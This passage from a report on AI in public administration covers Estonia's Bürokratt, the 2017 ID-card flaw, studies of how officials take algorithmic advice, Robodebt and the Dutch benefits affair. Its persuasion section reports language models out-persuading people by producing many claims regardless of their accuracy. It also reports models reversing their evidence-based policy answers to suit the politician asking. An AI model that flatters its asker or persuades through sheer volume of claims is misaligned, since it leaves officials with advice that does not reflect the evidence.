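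In September, Liutkevicius (2025) presented a four-stage plan for Bürokratt, Estonia's public-service assistant. The first stage was the existing chatbots, which answer questions by searching an institution's documents. The second was an assistant for a whole subject area, the third an assistant that offers an institution's services without using sensitive data, and the fourth a personalised assistant. According to GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its 'Siri of public services'*, the plan also included a shared knowledge base and a classifier to manage handovers between agencies' assistants, and work on personalised agents was due to start in 2026.

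The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025, updated November 2026) reports that Bürokratt was running in 22 public-sector service environments in March 2026, most of which reported benefits. Bürokratt's managers count correct answers, but the entry gives no success rate. In June 2026 RIA's *Artificial Intelligence* still described Bürokratt as an assistant that helps people find information about public services and refers them to staff when it gets stuck.

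In November the justice and digital ministry published ratings of widely used AI applications. According to Äripäev's *Ministeerium* (2026), it put three, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, on a red list of products that nobody in Estonia should use, and put Bürokratt, the state's own assistant, on a yellow list. Institutions have to assess certain risks before they adopt a yellow-listed product.

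Bürokratt's slow progress is good evidence that a data network does not by itself produce AI coordination. X-Road was almost 20 years old when the Bürokratt project began, yet the project's designers still had to work out which assistant should answer, what each could lawfully see and who was responsible for errors. The OECD entry attributes delays partly to high standards for security and reliability. The UAE may move faster with its shared platform, FedAI, but it will have to answer the same questions.

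### The identity-card flaw of 2017

Estonians use a state identity card with a chip to sign in to services and sign documents. The chip holds a private key, which must stay secret, and others use a matching public key to check signatures. The arrangement is secure only if nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

At the end of August 2017, researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic warned Estonia that an attacker could calculate the private key of one of its recent ID cards and sign documents as the card's owner. Software from the chip's manufacturer, Infineon, followed too regular a pattern when choosing the prime numbers behind the keys. The computing needed to attack one card would have cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. The flaw affected about 760,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people.

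The government announced the problem within about a week and restricted access to the directory of public keys. Engineers prepared an update that replaced the weak keys with a type the same chips could use safely. On 3 November the government suspended the affected cards' certificates until their owners updated them online or at a service point. Doctors and other heavy users had priority for updates. Many people could sign in with Mobile-ID in the meantime, because it used different chips. The authorities knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw.

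Keeping the databases apart gave no protection because almost all of the services accepted the same card. Even with excellent security of their own, the tax board and a hospital could have let in an impostor with a perfect signature. An AI model that every agency used could also be a shared weakness, and it could be harder to repair because a model's bad judgement may appear only in certain cases, whereas engineers could identify exactly which keys were weak and replace them. The remedies that worked in 2017 were an alternative that did not share the faulty part and a tested way to replace that part.

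Shared components also have advantages. One update repaired cards across the country, and a small state cannot afford a separate team of security experts in every ministry. Estonia is now pooling more of its infrastructure for such reasons. RIA will take over central services such as networks, platforms and office computers by the end of 2029, with about 50 fewer staff, according to ERR's *Riik hakkab keskseid IT-teenuseid RIA alla koondama*. The agencies can keep their records separate, but more agencies will rely on the same technicians. Estonia also keeps copies of its most important registers in Luxembourg in case it is invaded or its server rooms are destroyed.

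### The American order on "information silos"

The United States has moved towards pooling the data itself. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agency heads to give designated federal officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and systems, to the extent the law allowed. It also directed them to remove internal rules that hindered sharing and combining data, and to seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order did not create a single national database, but agencies now had to justify keeping their data separate.

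Pooling data can make fraud easier to find. If someone claims the same benefit in two states, a single search of a combined table shows the duplicate, while with separate databases someone has to query both. An AI could also find patterns in pooled data that no one had thought to look for. On X-Road, it would need permission from every database owner, and any of them could refuse. This makes the Estonian design slower to search but harder to misuse. A thief who broke into one Estonian register would get only one kind of record, instead of everything in a pooled database.

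Pooling data also leaves the semantic problem unsolved. In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected SAVE, its service for checking citizenship, to Social Security records. Texas checked more than 18 million registered voters and announced that 2,724 were potential non-citizens. County officials then found that some of them had already proved their citizenship. Social Security records can be years out of date because people who become citizens do not always report it. A record may therefore show only that someone was not a citizen when it was last updated, which is a poor reason to question their right to vote.

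In May 2025 the Department of Agriculture cited the order when it demanded data on food assistance recipients, including names, addresses and Social Security numbers. More than half of the states complied, but a group of others sued, and in October a federal judge in California temporarily barred the department from withholding money from them over their refusal. An agency that runs an Estonian register can block another agency's future queries by withdrawing its permission, but the states that complied had no similar way to cut off access to the copies they had handed over.

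## Do officials follow algorithmic advice? The experiments

An AI that could query every register in a country would still coordinate very little if officials ignored its recommendations. Psychologists have studied how people treat algorithmic advice for decades, mostly with students and paid volunteers. In some experiments people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser, and in others they stop using an algorithm that clearly outperforms them. The experiments put people in different situations, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Far fewer experiments have involved working officials, and very little is known about how language models affect their decisions.

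### Measuring how far people move

In the standard experiment, a volunteer looks at a photograph of a crowd and guesses how many people are in it. She then sees an adviser's estimate and may revise her own. Researchers express the revision as her weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she first guesses 100, the advice is 140 and her final answer is 130. She has moved 30 of the 40 steps towards the advice, so her weight on advice is

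(130 − 100) ÷ (140 − 100) = 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75

A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If she overshoots and answers 150, the formula gives 1.25, which researchers usually record as 1. If her first guess had been 140, the formula would divide by zero, so researchers cannot use it for people whose first guess matched the advice.

The formula measures how far people move towards the advice, not whether their guesses improve. If the crowd really numbered 105, the volunteer would have done better to keep her first guess. When the adviser is another ordinary person, meeting halfway works best on average, because two people's errors often partly cancel. If one guess is 20 too high and the other is 10 too low, their average is 5 too high. People usually move only 30 to 35% of the way, according to earlier research summarised in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg,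 Minson and Moore, 2019).

Many official decisions are yes or no, such as whether to grant a permit, so researchers cannot measure how far an official moves towards the advice. They can instead compare the decisions of officials who see the advice with those of officials who do not. They can also ask people to choose between their own judgement and an algorithm's for a whole series of cases. The best-known evidence of distrust in algorithms comes from experiments of this second type.

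### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 volunteers to play admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real past applicants had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same information. Some volunteers first made 15 practice forecasts and saw after each one how far off they and the model were. Others saw only their own results, only the model's, or none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

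The model was mediocre but clearly better than the volunteers. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the applicants' actual results, compared with 0.16 for the volunteers' forecasts. Yet volunteers who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even when they had just seen it outperform them. Seeing their own larger errors did not discourage them from betting on their own forecasts in the same way. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

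They found the same pattern in four further studies, with 206, 410, 1,036 and 354 people. In two of these, volunteers ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The size of the effect varied a good deal. The published test results correspond to correlations from 0.12 to 0.38 between seeing both forecasters at work and betting against the model, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

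"Aversion" is a strong word for the smaller of these effects. In the largest study, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% bet on it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% still did if they had. Participants also expected far too much of the model at first. Those who had seen no forecasts thought it would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six. Officials may be similarly disappointed if a minister launches an AI adviser with great fanfare.

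Logg and colleagues, by contrast, found that people preferred advice from an algorithm. In one experiment, they gave all participants the same advice but told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates.

| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from "people" |
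|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's place in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whether two strangers would like each other | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

In the first task the difference was 0.42 standard deviations. If the scores had followed a bell curve, a random person from the "algorithm" group would have moved further than a random person from the "people" group about 62% of the time. The preference was noticeable, but people did not follow the algorithm blindly. Both groups gave the advice less weight than it deserved, since it was only one pound off. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the matchmaking experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

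Both teams can be right, because Dietvorst's volunteers lost confidence after they had seen the model make mistakes, and Logg's had seen none. Logg and colleagues point out that before Dietvorst's volunteers had any feedback, they preferred the model or had no clear preference.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Dietvorst's volunteers mostly chose between the model's forecasts and their own, and people tend to overrate their own judgement. Logg and colleagues tested this by giving 403 people the airline task without any feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate.

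Dietvorst's volunteers also had to accept or reject the model for the whole set of forecasts, while Logg's could move their estimates part of the way toward the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues later found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly. A ministry that wanted its staff to use an AI could therefore let them change the AI's recommendations a little, though some changes would make good advice worse.

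Like Dietvorst's volunteers, an experienced official has her own opinion and remembers the system's mistakes, but only the ones she hears about. If a benefits office wrongly refuses someone who does not appeal, the official who followed the AI's advice never learns that it was wrong. The outcome of an economic forecast may not be known for ten years, after she has changed jobs. Officials could therefore keep trusting an AI with such work even if it did the work badly.

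### Professionals and civil servants

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in American national security and compared them with 301 online volunteers. Both groups estimated a man's weight and the probability of three events, including Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. The professionals gave much less weight than the volunteers did to advice from any source, so they showed little of the usual preference for algorithms.

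Resisting advice made the professionals less accurate than the amateurs when the advice came from an algorithm. But the experiment used only three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong on one. It gave a 12% chance that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and one did so on 29 December. With so few questions, the experiment is stronger evidence that professionals resist advice than that they are wrong to do so.

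People who resist advice in general may still show automation bias. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for this bias in the Netherlands. They gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some people believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. In the second, participants also accepted advice more readily when it fit a stereotype, which the researchers call selective adherence. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority with a bad reputation, whether the prediction came from software or an expert.

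The third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, again showed no sign of automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the timing may explain the second result. The country had recently learned that its tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, so officials had good reason to be careful. If they are right, officials could become less careful as memories of the scandal fade.

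Comparing algorithmic advice with a human expert's advice can show whether people trust software more than experts, but it can't show whether they defer too much to both, because the two groups would look alike. It is also much easier to be sceptical of advice in a questionnaire than at the end of a day with 60 files on the desk.

If officials adhere selectively, accepting an AI's advice mainly about people they already suspect, the AI will influence many decisions about unpopular groups and few about everyone else, even if its error rate is the same for both.

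Evidence from real work is somewhat more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how staff on a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania decided which reports to investigate. Their software showed a risk score for each family, but a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they also had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas an official who sees only a finished recommendation would have no such information to judge it by.

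### A risk score in a Wisconsin courtroom

The best way to find out whether advice changes official decisions is to give it in randomly chosen real cases and withhold it in others. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides whether people who have just been arrested must pay bail to stay free until their trial. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple formula based on age and criminal record, scores the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Separate rules turn the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

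A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only in even-numbered cases. In the early data, which cover 1,891 cases, the judge released people on a signed promise to return, with no money to pay, in 74.8% of cases without the printout and 74.4% of cases with it. The judge set bail above $1,000 in 11.2% of cases without the printout and 11.9% of cases with it. Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect.

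The small average effect could combine opposite effects on women and men. Among women, 84% were released on a promise with the printout and 79% without it. Among men, the shares were 72% and 74%. Imai and colleagues consider these differences only suggestive because just 400 of the cases involved women.

This trial also illustrates why agreement is a poor measure of influence. The judge was stricter with people who had high scores whether or not there was a printout, presumably because a long criminal record both raises the score and worries judges. The cases with a printout therefore can't show on their own whether the judge was following the formula.

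The low uptake was not necessarily a failure, because Imai and colleagues' analysis suggests that the PSA's recommendations may have been harsher than necessary, unless preventing any new crime is given high priority. Their data come from one county and an early stage of the trial. The PSA is also far less capable than a modern language model, so an adviser that could explain its recommendations might have had more effect.

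A second trial of the same formula, in Utah, makes it possible to compare how well the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone decide. *Triage Score* (2026) sets out how to make this comparison, which is hard because nobody can observe what a person in jail would have done if released. In Wisconsin, lawyers sometimes told the judge things that the researchers never learned. The Utah researchers have all the information that the judges had, so they can more easily separate the effect of a decision from the reasons for it.

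### When the adviser can argue

The algorithms in these experiments mostly gave only a number or a short recommendation. A language model can also give reasons, answer objections and continue the conversation for as long as the person is willing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

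In the first study, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader about it for around 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something harmless, the AI moved people about 13 points towards the position it was defending. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points, although they had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

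The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it wrote more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

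That last result is worrying for a busy ministry, where an official may have time to check only three of the 37 claims in a fluent memo. Limiting memo length might therefore be a modest safeguard, though nobody has tested it on officials.

Persuasion can also get people to act. In another study, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to collect for the charity raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

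None of the people the AI tried to persuade took part as officials, and most risked nothing by changing their minds. A minister has rival advisers, a party and a budget, and must defend the decision in public. Expertise may also help officials resist persuasion a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Hackenburg and colleagues also instructed their AI to argue for one side, which a government would presumably not do with its own adviser.

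The effect had mostly faded when the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. But a minister may sign an order within days of being persuaded, and the order stays in force after her enthusiasm fades. She can also consult the AI again every day, which might renew the effect.

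An AI adviser might be more persuasive if it tailored its case to each minister. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. One team found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but another found only small effects.

Tailoring advice to its recipient can also weaken an AI's influence. For *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch gave language models requests like those officials might write and varied details such as which politician would receive the answer. In one example, the request repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer, but replacing a centre-left German politician with a centre-right one reversed the model's answer about which policy the evidence most strongly supported. Such reversals did not happen every time, and the tests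 were small.

If a model's advice shifts towards the views of whoever is asking, officials will rarely disagree with it, and the model will look very influential. But it could not coordinate anything. If electricity ran short on a cold evening, the energy minister might read that the evidence favours cutting train services, while the transport minister might read that it favours cutting power to factories. Each would follow the advice, and their plans would clash.

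### What officials do with chatbots

Governments have published more about which chatbots they provide than about what officials do with the answers. Britain's Redbox, a government tool for tasks such as research and summarising documents, had more than 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. That average of about five messages per user doesn't show whether officials were drafting routine emails or asking important questions about tax policy. By October the government was winding Redbox down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT access for 2,500 civil servants.

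Officials' questions to AI chatbots are mostly private. *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain some of the questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. They were simple, such as which podcasts he should appear on and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious", according to AlgorithmWatch.

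Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He would also ask for two or three more ideas, think, and ask again, usually four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister. Both statements could be true if the ministry counts only formal use, but official records could then leave out the use that matters most. No one could calculate Wildberger's weight on advice, because by the fifth round he could not easily separate his own first estimate from the chatbot's.

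Tracing a finished policy back to a chatbot is equally difficult. In April 2025 several chatbots, when asked how to fix trade deficits, gave roughly the formula that matched the American government's new tariffs. AlgorithmWatch thinks the administration may have taken it from one of them but concedes that this can't be proved. The formula is simple enough for an official to have thought of it unaided. The chatbots' answers also included warnings that it was crude and risky, so if someone did copy it, they ignored those warnings.

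### Over years and in a crisis

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but a national system would run for decades. The most useful evidence on whether algorithmic advice keeps its influence over time comes from Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score whenever they set bail. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. She found that the law at first changed quite sharply how judges set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly. Over the following years, the judges drifted back towards their old habits.

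Kentucky's judges had set bail without scores for years and could go back to their old habits. An official who joined a ministry after its AI arrived would have no experience of working without it, so uptake of its advice might rise over a generation instead of fading. Pressure from above could also increase uptake, for example where a government grades its ministers on how fast they adopt AI. No experiment has followed officials long enough to show whether uptake rises or fades.

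A crisis is harder still to study. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews research in which complex tasks and time pressure tend to increase overreliance on automated advice, and a national emergency involves both. The paper also reports that people rely less blindly on automation when they must answer for their decisions. A minister in an emergency knows that an inquiry will follow, which may make her more careful, or may lead her to follow the system's advice so that she can cite it in her defence. That advice could also be at its least reliable if the emergency resembles nothing in the AI's data.

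Governments could study how their own officials use algorithmic advice. Each year, in a random sample of ordinary cases, officials could record their decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. To study emergencies, governments would need drills in which some of the AI's recommendations were deliberately wrong and the officials did not know which.

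## Robodebt: an institution that acted on wrong automated results

Experiments on algorithmic advice measure whether a person accepts it, but a government department can act on automated results that its own staff believe are wrong. The Australian government did this from 2015 to 2019 in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, which used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former benefit recipients.

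Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink service, ran it, and the Department of Social Services handled benefits policy and law. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later established most of the facts. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the inquiry report's overview chapter.

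Despite its nickname, Robodebt was simple automation, not advanced AI. The software matched records, did some arithmetic and applied a few fixed rules. It did not learn from data or predict anything, and a spreadsheet could have done the central calculation.

### How averaging created a debt

The scheme worked in five steps:

1. The tax office supplied the income that employers had reported paying a person in a financial year.
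2. The software compared this with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink.
3. If the two differed, the department wrote to the person and asked for an explanation online.
4. If the person did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.
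5. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit the person had received, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then demanded the money back and could add a 10% penalty.

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they had little or no income, but averaging income did not account for differences between fortnights.

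Take Mia, an invented café worker. From July to December she earned A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total, and claimed no benefits. The café then closed, and she lived on benefits from January to June. In each of those 13 fortnights she truthfully reported that she had earned nothing. The tax record showed A$26,000 for the year, so the software calculated

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

and assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work.

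Suppose, to keep the sums simple, that the full benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone who earned A$1,000 would be entitled to

A$500 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$50

Although Mia owed nothing, the software would therefore calculate that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. The total would be A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

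The tax record and Mia's reports were both accurate. As with household size in the Estonian example, the mistake was to treat two figures as if they meant the same thing. If the café had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have divided her pay across 13 fortnights and found no debt, but employers only had to give the financial year. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight all year, but it goes wrong for people with irregular or short-term work, as many people on benefits have.

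### A reversed burden of proof

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. It treated a difference between them as a reason to investigate, and its staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, require the employer to supply details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the difference itself as grounds for a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

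People often found it hard to prove their past earnings. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, although its own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department left its compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. Many letters also went to old addresses.

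Replying could also lead to a debt. If Mia had logged on, she would have seen the café's name and the sum of A$26,000. Both were correct, so she might well have confirmed them. The screen would have shown no warning that the software would then average the sum and raise a debt against her.

In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people who were sent a letter made contact. At that rate, the other 60% would face averaging, regardless of how they had earned their money. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

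Under Robodebt, a debt arose if nobody did anything, whereas under the old procedure it arose only if someone acted. No official had to accept the software's results before they took effect, so the department could act on results that no official believed. An experiment on officials' trust in the software would therefore have missed this.

### Budgets and doubts

The government announced the scheme in its May 2015 budget as the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, staff would have needed about 43 years, so the savings depended on removing staff from the process. The government expected the reviews to bring in A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 each. If an officer had spent a day phoning employers about each case, much of that money would have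 gone on wages.

Karen Harfield, a senior manager at Human Services, told the Royal Commission that by about September 2016 she knew averaging was affecting more people than intended. The New Daily (2022) reported that senior staff resisted an overhaul of the scheme because the budget required a high number of reviews.

Some officials had objected from the start. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) lists many of their warnings. In 2014 Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with lawyers or outsiders. Her director agreed but felt he had no time. In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to her supervisor that staff were being asked to "commit a fraudulent act" by ignoring evidence that no debt existed. A year later she wrote to the head of the department,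 who she feared was being misled.

Luke Baker, who reviewed Centrelink decisions when people challenged them, said the way the debts arose seemed "bizarre or magical" (InDaily, 2023). He said staff had not been trained to review decisions based on averaging, and that the files no longer explained how a debt had arisen.

Doubts like these had little effect because a sceptical officer could at best correct the files that reached her desk, while from September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. To stop the notices, she had to persuade people whose budget depended on them. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Executive summary* of its disciplinary inquiries describes workplace cultures that discouraged openness and courage. SBS reported that colleagues often saw critics inside Human Services as delaying government policy.

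One official went from criticizing the scheme to defending it. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, emailed her concerns about averaging in January 2015. Two years later, she intentionally misled the watchdog investigating the scheme, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

A more capable system might have noticed that Mia had no pay after December. Taylor also noticed such problems, but the scheme continued for more than three years after she first reported them. An institution that needs a certain result can ignore a better analysis from an official or an AI.

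### Five years of legal warnings

Lawyers told the government repeatedly that averaging had no legal basis.

| Date | Who gave the warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | The proposal to Cabinet left out averaging |
| July 2017 | Peter Hanks, a barrister, at a conference | A government lawyer sent a summary to the head of Human Services, and the scheme continued |
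| August 2018 | Clayton Utz, a law firm hired by Social Services | Its advice stayed a draft, and nobody acted on it |
| March 2019 | Australian Government Solicitor, the government's law office | Human Services agreed to consult the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General, who advises the government on major legal questions | The government gave up debts based only on averaging two months later |

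The first warning reached Scott Morrison, then social services minister, in February 2015. Officials told him that the plan would need a change in the law, and he agreed that they should develop it. But by early March the proposal for Cabinet said that no new law was necessary and, falsely, that the way the government assessed income would not change. A new law would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier, and Parliament might well have refused to pass it.

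The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal bodies, had a good chance to stop the scheme in early 2017. Newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts, and Human Services had paused the online system to improve it. Social Services first gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no law for it. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 warning and falsely said the scheme had changed since then. In April he reported that the system met the legal requirements. Ministers then quoted his report to rebut critics, so his investigation probably did more harm than good.

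The tax office also tried to intervene. Macdonald reports that in July 2017 one of its senior directors asked Human Services to stop using the office's data until the department gave assurances about how it was using them. The department continued the averaging. By contrast, the owner of a database on Estonia's X-Road can block another body's queries.

People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, sometimes won. Several tribunal members ruled that averaging income could not by itself prove a debt. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. It should have considered an appeal, which might have settled the question for everyone. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, so others with the same problem could not easily find out about them.

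Two Federal Court cases ended the practice in 2019. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of avoiding a judgment. But her case also prompted the request for the Solicitor-General's advice, which left the government with no defence in the second case, brought by Deanna Amato. On 19 November, a minister announced the end of debts based only on averaging. The settlement in Amato's case became final shortly afterwards, and the court declared that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed.

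Stopping the calculation took five years from the first legal warning and almost three from the first wave of press reports, though Mia could have explained its flaw in a minute. In her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called it disheartening that the institutional checks had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

For automated decisions, the Royal Commission recommended a clear way to have a decision reviewed, a plain explanation of the process, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that outside experts could examine them. Publication would probably have exposed Robodebt's error, which is easy to see once the rule is known: it could divide six months' pay by 26 fortnights, a full year. A large language model has no comparably short rule to publish, so experts would have to test it on many cases instead.

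### Refunds, settlements and penalties

According to the Senate committee report *Accountability and justice*, the government unlawfully raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people. In 2020, after the Solicitor-General advised that it would lose a class action, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled others' unpaid debts.

The refunds could not undo the harm. Some people went without food, and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The court heard from the mothers of two of those who died, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick.

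The Federal Court approved a first settlement of A$112 million in June 2021. It covered interest on the money the government had taken, as the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains. More than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

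The Royal Commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigators, and the class action's lawyers appealed against the old settlement. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new one, which gives the victims another A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for a share, so the average payment will be about A$3,800. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who chose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028, almost 12 years after the full launch.

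The scheme also did not deliver the promised savings. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services in 2023, quoted the Royal Commission's estimate that implementing, administering and otherwise dealing with it had cost the government about A$971 million.

Few of the people responsible faced serious consequences. The Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Only four still worked for the public service, and their penalties ranged from reprimands to demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and Mark Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell, a Human Services manager, had intentionally misled colleagues in Social Services in 2015. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official for prosecution, partly because key admissions they had made to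 it could not be used in a criminal court.

The Royal Commission had criticised Morrison, who later became prime minister. The anti-corruption investigation cleared him and blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to notice that the advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

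A Dutch scandal from the same years involved software that did learn from data. From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which childcare benefit claims to check. The model had learned from past claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it scored each new one. Officials then examined the highest-scoring claims by hand. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority later found this use unlawful and discriminatory.

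Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials who received a high-scoring file got no explanation of why the software had flagged the family as suspicious. The officials' checks can also appear to confirm such a model, because if they mostly check high-scoring families, they will find most errors among those families.

The model selected files for checking, and officials then decided the outcomes under the tax authority's strict reading of the law. Under that reading, a parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. If she had received €12,000 over a year and €200 of her own contribution was missing, she might have to repay all €12,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Investigators also targeted everyone who used certain childcare agencies, so many families came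 under investigation without being selected by the model.

Here too, people inside and outside the institution objected. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow her advice. That August the Dutch ombudsman publicly reached a similar conclusion. He was right, unlike his Australian counterpart, who misjudged Robodebt that same year, but the strict reading of the law still lasted two more years.

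The affair left tens of thousands of parents in difficulty, and some lost their homes. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000.

The Netherlands had to change its law first, because even a perfectly accurate model would still have referred the parent with the missing €200 to an office that demanded €12,000. In Australia, by contrast, the law already protected Mia, and a phone call to her old employer would have settled her case.

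## AI agents that must work together: experiments and connecting protocols

In Australia's Robodebt affair, the tax office supplied accurate income figures, Human Services pursued the savings in its budget, and together they produced debts that people did not owe. AI agents in different state bodies could fail in a similar way, with each doing the job its agency gave it but producing results that conflict. Researchers have tested groups of language models on small problems of this kind, often games with fewer than ten agents. No known experiment has put such agents in charge of real ministries.

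### Conflicting goals, private information and weak promises

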